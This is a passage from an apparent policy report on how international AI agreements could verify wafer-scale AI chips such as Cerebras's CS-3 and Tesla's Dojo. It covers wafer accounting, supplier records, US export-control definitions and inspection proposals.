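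| Cutting | Every wafer | Edges trimmed, fields left together | Every logic wafer | Every logic wafer |
| Bonding or fan-out equipment | CoWoS or similar | None to join dies | Wafer-sized fan-out | Wafer-sized CoWoS |
| HBM | 8 stacks on a Blackwell Ultra | None | None on the tile, some on Dojo's interface cards | Up to 64 stacks |
| Ordinary DRAM | In host servers | In servers and memory units | In host servers | In host servers |
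| Power modules | Roughly 1 kW per GPU | Custom, 25 kW per wafer | Custom, 15 kW per tile | Custom, power not disclosed |
| Cooling | Air or small cold plates | One cold plate across the wafer | One cold plate across the tile | One cold plate across the package |
| Test equipment | Sorts dies, then tests packages | Maps the faults on a whole wafer | Sorts dies, then tests the tile | Sorts dies and memory stacks, then tests the package |
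| Final assembly | Many contract manufacturers | Cerebras's own plant, then contract manufacturers | Wafer-sized modules | Wafer-sized modules |

### Traces of an uncut wafer

Wiring in the scribe lines is the most specific sign of a wafer-scale chip, because ordinary wafers have no working circuits there. Inspectors could find it under a microscope, or in the mask designs before the factory prints any wafers. Large silicon interposers also have wires that cross exposure borders, but they contain no processor cores.

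Any uncut wafer has to connect its fields, but the method can vary. In the design that Iff and colleagues simulated, a second wafer bridges the borders between fields, so an inspector would have to look for two uncut wafers bonded face to face.

Cerebras's mask orders would stand out in purchasing records. A chip factory normally uses one set of masks for a very large number of wafers, but Cerebras gets new upper-layer masks for each batch. If a batch is the usual 25 wafers, the 18,500 wafers for the calculated frontier run would need 740 sets of these masks. Few other customers would order masks this way. But a designer who relied entirely on configurable links would not need the extra masks, so ordinary mask orders do not rule out a wafer-scale chip.

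Many chipmakers send whole wafers to another company for cutting, so a whole wafer leaving the factory is not suspicious by itself. A wafer that nobody cuts afterwards is the sign of a wafer-scale chip, so an inspector at the factory gate would have to know where each shipment goes and what happens to it there.

The parts that touch the wafer are easier to recognise. A cold plate or electrical connector more than 200 mm across, made for a single piece of silicon, has few other uses. Any powerful wafer-scale machine must remove heat from the whole surface, so a large cooling plate is hard to avoid. The flexible connector is specific to Cerebras, while Tesla solders its voltage regulators directly to the package.

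Each CS-3 has 84 power modules, so 18,500 machines would need about 1.55 million. An inspector with the module maker's sales records could check the declared number of wafers by dividing the number of modules sold by 84. The divisor would have to change with each generation of machine.

Cooling equipment can be visible from outside a building. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras's Oklahoma site has a 6,000-ton chiller plant that produces water at 5 °C. That is about 21 MW of cooling, enough for at most 840 CS-3s. Cooling may become less distinctive, since Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need 1.5 to 1.7 litres of water a minute per kilowatt, close to Nvidia's 1.5. Other large data centres also have chillers, so an inspector could use a chiller plant only to decide where to look more closely.

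A checklist copied from the CS-3 could miss other designs. A threshold of 25 kW per device, for example, would miss the Dojo tile at 15 kW and probably Ouroboros, the simulated Chinese design whose memory arrays would draw about 6.6 kW. The features that are hard to avoid follow from the size of the device: a very large area of processor silicon in one unit, current and cooling spread across its face, and some way to tolerate defects. An uncut wafer also needs a test that locates its faults.

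### Cerebras's suppliers

A verifier could count wafers at several points in the production process Cerebras describes in its prospectus. TSMC makes the wafers, and the Taiwanese packaging company ASE adds redistribution layers (extra wiring on the surface). Cerebras then packages and tests the wafers at its plant in Sunnyvale, California. Contract manufacturers assemble the systems, and Cerebras runs the final tests. The company says it can trace every product through this process.

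Cerebras depends on TSMC for every wafer but has no long-term supply commitment. Moving to another factory would require new proprietary processes, which could be expensive and slow. Several other parts each come from a single supplier, and some of these suppliers are too small to handle large swings in demand. Wafers take so long to make that Cerebras has to order them well before it is sure it can sell the machines.

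Cerebras depends on several outside suppliers, so a large increase in production would show up in their order books months before the machines existed. The supply chain may be sturdier than a prospectus suggests, because prospectuses list even remote risks. The dependence is also specific to Cerebras, since a government with its own chip factory could develop its own power modules and do the packaging itself.

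Growth in orders will soon be a poor warning sign on its own. Cerebras reports more than 100 exaflops of deployed computing capacity. If that total is based on its advertised 125 petaflops per machine, it equals about 800 CS-3s, and the frontier run would need 23 times as many. But OpenAI's 750-megawatt contract could involve up to 30,000 machines, so an order big enough for a frontier run may look like an ordinary commercial one.

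### Counting wafers at a declared factory

Uncut wafers are unusually easy to count, because each one becomes at most one device. In any period, a factory's records should satisfy

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers.

Consider an invented factory that starts 50,000 advanced wafers a month and makes both GPUs and wafer-scale chips.

| Entry for one month | Wafers |
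|---|---|
| Started | 50,000 |
| Scrapped during production | 1,000 |
| Increase in unfinished wafers | 200 |
| Finished | 48,800 |
| Finished and cut into dies | 47,260 |
| Finished and kept whole | 1,540 |

Suppose the assembly plant reports 1,500 new machines, 25 rejected wafers and 15 wafers added to its stock. These account for 1,540 wafers, so the two sets of records match. At that rate, the factory would supply 18,480 whole wafers in a year, almost exactly the number the frontier run needs with CS-3s at 40% utilisation.

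The same check is much weaker for GPUs. The wafers that this factory cuts in a year could contain up to 41 million large dies, and the number that work depends on the yield. If inspectors misjudged the yield by one percentage point, their count would be off by about 408,000 dies, which is more than the 289,000 H100s that the frontier run would need. Inspectors can correct this error by counting HBM stacks and finished packages.

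How accurate does the wafer count have to be? Let σ be the standard error of the yearly balance, meaning the typical size of an honest discrepancy. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the missing number exceeds 1.645σ, random error will cause a false alarm 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of noticing M missing wafers, they need

M − 1.645σ ≥ 1.645σ, or σ ≤ M/3.3.

The next table applies this to the factory's yearly total of 600,000 wafers.

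| Run | Wafers | Share of yearly starts | Largest acceptable σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations, CS-4 at 40% utilisation | 9,300 | 1.6% | 2,800 wafers |
| 10²⁷ operations, CS-3 at 40% | 18,500 | 3.1% | 5,600 wafers |
| 10²⁷ operations, CS-3 at 7% | 106,000 | 18% | 32,000 wafers |
| 10²⁴ operations, CS-3 at 40% | 19 | 0.003% | 6 wafers |
| 10²⁴ operations, CS-3 at 7% | 106 | 0.02% | 32 wafers |

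For the frontier run, an error of about 1% of yearly wafer starts would be acceptable with CS-3s, and about 0.5% with CS-4s. Factories should be able to do much better, because they track each wafer through hundreds of steps. Scrap is the weak point, because the example factory scraps 12,000 wafers a year, more than the CS-4 run needs. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped wafers as well as the paperwork, and follow the wafers that the factory uses for tests and experiments.

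A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations could be done with nineteen wafers, which would fit in a single standard carrier. Statistics on yearly totals are useless at this scale, so inspectors would need to account for every wafer by its serial number.

A wafer's defects could help identify it. Each WSE-3 has dozens of faulty cores among its 970,000, so two wafers are extremely unlikely to have the same pattern of faults. An inspector could compare a fault map made at the factory with one made in the data centre to confirm that the wafer is the same. Cores that fail later would add to the pattern without erasing it. None of the published plans discussed here proposes this for Cerebras machines, and it would require the company's cooperation.

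For a system-on-wafer, a verifier would need to account for dies and carriers separately. The die yield is uncertain, as it is for GPUs, but the packaging plant uses one wafer-sized carrier for each tile. Counting carriers would therefore be the better check for Dojo-like machines, and the 32,000 tiles in the calculated run would be a very large number for any such plant.

### How American export rules classify these machines

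The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has already defined what counts as an AI chip in its export rules. These rules are not a verification system, but they show which definitions cover wafer-scale machines.

In October 2023, BIS gave chip factories a warning sign to help them spot customers who understated their chips' performance. The sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors but no HBM, so it would not have triggered the warning, though a separate limit on computing performance still applied to it.

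BIS replaced this approach in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process is a controlled data-centre chip. They can set the presumption aside if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. These higher limits are still too low for the WSE-3, which has about 48 billion transistors in each of its 84 fields.

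Factories can also set aside the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer. The BIS list of 33 approved designers includes Cerebras and Tesla. Approval lets a factory rely on the designer's own statement of performance, but the designer's chips are still subject to control.

That performance figure is the most important test. BIS calculates it as

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length.

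A multiply-accumulate counts as two ordinary operations, so a chip's score is its trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each input. Only dense arithmetic counts, so Cerebras's advertised 125 petaflops can't be used to calculate the score. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled regardless of its memory or packaging.

| Device | Dense 16-bit petaflops | Score | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
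|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 | 12.5 to 15.6 | 200,000 to 250,000 | 42 to 52 |
| CS-2's wafer | 7.5 | 120,000 | 25 |
| Dojo tile | 9 | 144,000 | 30 |
| One D1 die from a Dojo tile | 0.36 | 5,760 | 1.2 |
| Yingtianhu wafer, if it reaches 1 petaflop | 1 | 16,000 | 3.3 |

The uncertainty about the WSE-3's dense speed makes no difference here. A single D1 is over the limit before TSMC builds it into a tile. A system-on-wafer made from smaller dies might be over the limit only if the rule treats the package as one integrated circuit. BIS counts transistors over the whole package to address a similar problem, that a customer could have modest dies packaged into something more powerful.

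TSMC made the Chinese Yingtianhu prototype on a 28 nm process. The 2025 presumption does not cover processes that old unless they use non-planar transistors. The performance limit would still apply to a full wafer, but the factory would have less reason to suspect that it was making an AI chip.

BIS also uses performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip. The WSE-3's density is at most 5.4 per square millimetre, compared with nearly 20 for an H100. A rule based only on density would therefore class the WSE-3, the world's largest AI chip, as fairly weak.

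BIS began controlling HBM itself in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The controls cover memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Under BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, some companies from the United States and certain other countries can ship HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without an individual licence.

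The HBM control covers separate memory products, so it does not apply to the SRAM inside the WSE-3, even though that SRAM delivers about 450 GB/s per square millimetre. The control would apply to SoW-X only in part. It covers the HBM stacks on their way to TSMC, but once they share a package with processors, the performance limit applies instead. The control's definition of HBM also includes DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so it might cover the DRAM wafer that Cerebras plans to bond to its CS-6, if a supplier shipped the wafer separately and it delivered more than about 92 TB/s.

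### The rules at the end of 2026

The December 2024 rule is in full effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. BIS published two more rules within days of each other in January 2025. One was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing that rule. It has stopped enforcing the rule but never formally removed it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The other January rule, which contains the transistor limits, remains in effect.

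A 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion. But Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything. BIS has confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need a licence for advanced chips, even if the chips go to another country.

BIS loosened its policy on direct sales to China in January 2026. It now reviews some licence applications for high-performance AI chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* gives the limits for case-by-case review as a performance score below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The WSE-3 would meet the memory limit because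 it has no DRAM in its package, but its performance score is about ten times the limit.

Export rules based on HBM don't cover wafer-scale chips built without it. These chips far exceed the thresholds in rules based on total dense performance or transistor count, so an agreement could borrow the definitions in those rules.

A verifier could also adapt BIS's reporting system, which requires factories to report every quarter which advanced chips they sold to certain designers, and how many. That is close to the data needed for wafer accounting, but the requirement covers only designers that BIS has not yet approved, so it leaves out Cerebras and Tesla. The system would need to include approved designers, and BIS kept the right to ask for reports on them.

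### What the verification proposals ask for

Proposals for AI agreements mostly describe inspections that would suit any chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests visits to chip factories to check that they make only permitted hardware, with inspectors stationed there permanently if necessary. At data centres, inspectors would check chip identifiers and activity logs, look for signs of tampering, and confirm that total computing power is below the agreed limit. The paper cites arms-control inspections in which teams count specific pieces of hardware under strict procedures.

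That precedent suits wafer-scale machines well because there are fewer of them to count. The frontier run would use 18,500 CS-3s or 289,000 H100s. A 25 kW machine would also be harder to overlook than a single GPU.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, proposes joint control of the entrances through which equipment reaches a data centre. They rate this highly feasible within two years, since fences and cameras already exist and the START nuclear treaty used similar controls. Cameras inside would show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. A CS-3 may have to go back to Cerebras for repair, so records would need to match each returning machine with the one that left.

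A count of machines does not show how they are being used, and operators can easily switch a Cerebras cluster between training and inference. Scher and colleagues therefore propose stationing inspectors at declared data centres to measure power, heat and network traffic.

Network traffic could be especially informative for Cerebras machines, because their links are slow and training uses them heavily. Take Kimi K3 with 185 requests, each advancing by 2,000 tokens per second. The activations entering each wafer would come to

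185 × 2,000 × 14 kB ≈ 5 GB/s,

or about 3% of a CS-3's link. In weight streaming with the smallest workable batch, the link would be full almost all the time, and every wafer would receive the same data. If the wafers kept the weights of the 2-trillion-parameter model in SRAM, as in the pipeline calculated earlier, the busiest links would carry about 43 GB/s.

These differences are large enough to measure without reading the data, but they do not prove that a cluster is training a model. An inference service that fetches KV caches from other machines would also have busy links, and a training run with larger batches would use its links less. Inspectors would need measurements from real clusters before they could trust such a test, and nobody has published any.

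Power is less informative, because a mixture of older and newer chips makes it hard to infer computing capacity from electricity use, as Scher and Thiergart warn. A data centre with both wafers and GPUs would pose the same problem. Power use can still help a verifier identify large sites. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to scrutinise customers whose data centres can run more than 10 MW of advanced chips, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule*. 400 CS-3s would draw that much power. The frontier run would need 46 times as much, but a run of 10²⁴ operations would need less than 3 MW even at 7% utilisation.

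### Undeclared factories and unfamiliar machines

Wafer accounting works only at factories that inspectors know about. This may not be a serious weakness for a frontier run, because a factory that can make tens of thousands of wafers at 7 nm or below is expensive to build and depends on equipment from very few companies. The finished cluster would also draw hundreds of megawatts.

Older factories are harder to cover because there are so many of them. At 28 nm, the frontier run might need 289,000 wafers, nearly six months' output from a factory that starts 50,000 a month. Production on that scale would be hard to miss. But a run of 10²⁴ operations might need only 289 wafers, which inspectors could not expect to notice at a factory they were not already monitoring. An agreement with such a low limit would have to rely on other evidence, such as inspections of data centres, records of unusual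 parts and reports from people involved.

Inspectors also have only Cerebras's and Tesla's machines to learn from, apart from research prototypes. A third designer could choose different masks, connectors and cooling, which is a good reason not to rely on the details of the CS-3. Such design differences matter less for wafer accounting, where inspectors track what happened to every wafer and do not need to recognise a particular product.

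Inspectors trained on GPUs might also not understand a new machine well enough to judge its performance. Factories already have this difficulty. BIS notes that contracts may forbid a factory to analyse a customer's design, and that performance is hard to determine from a design file. It therefore prefers facts that a factory can check, such as the manufacturing process and the approximate number of transistors. Both are easy to establish for an uncut wafer, because the factory knows the process and can multiply its transistor density by the chip's area of 46,225 mm². The resulting transistor count is far above any limit in the rules.

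Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off machines that inspectors still can't assess, and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. This would protect the agreement against unfamiliar designs, but it would also disrupt non-AI work on wafer-scale machines. Sandia National Laboratories is a Cerebras customer, and the Yingtianhu team tested its prototype on linear algebra. The draft would allow different checks for sites that are unlikely to run AI or are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues also suggest limiting the numerical precision that chips can use, to separate AI from other computing. Laboratories would have to show inspectors enough of their work to qualify, which may be difficult where the work is secret.
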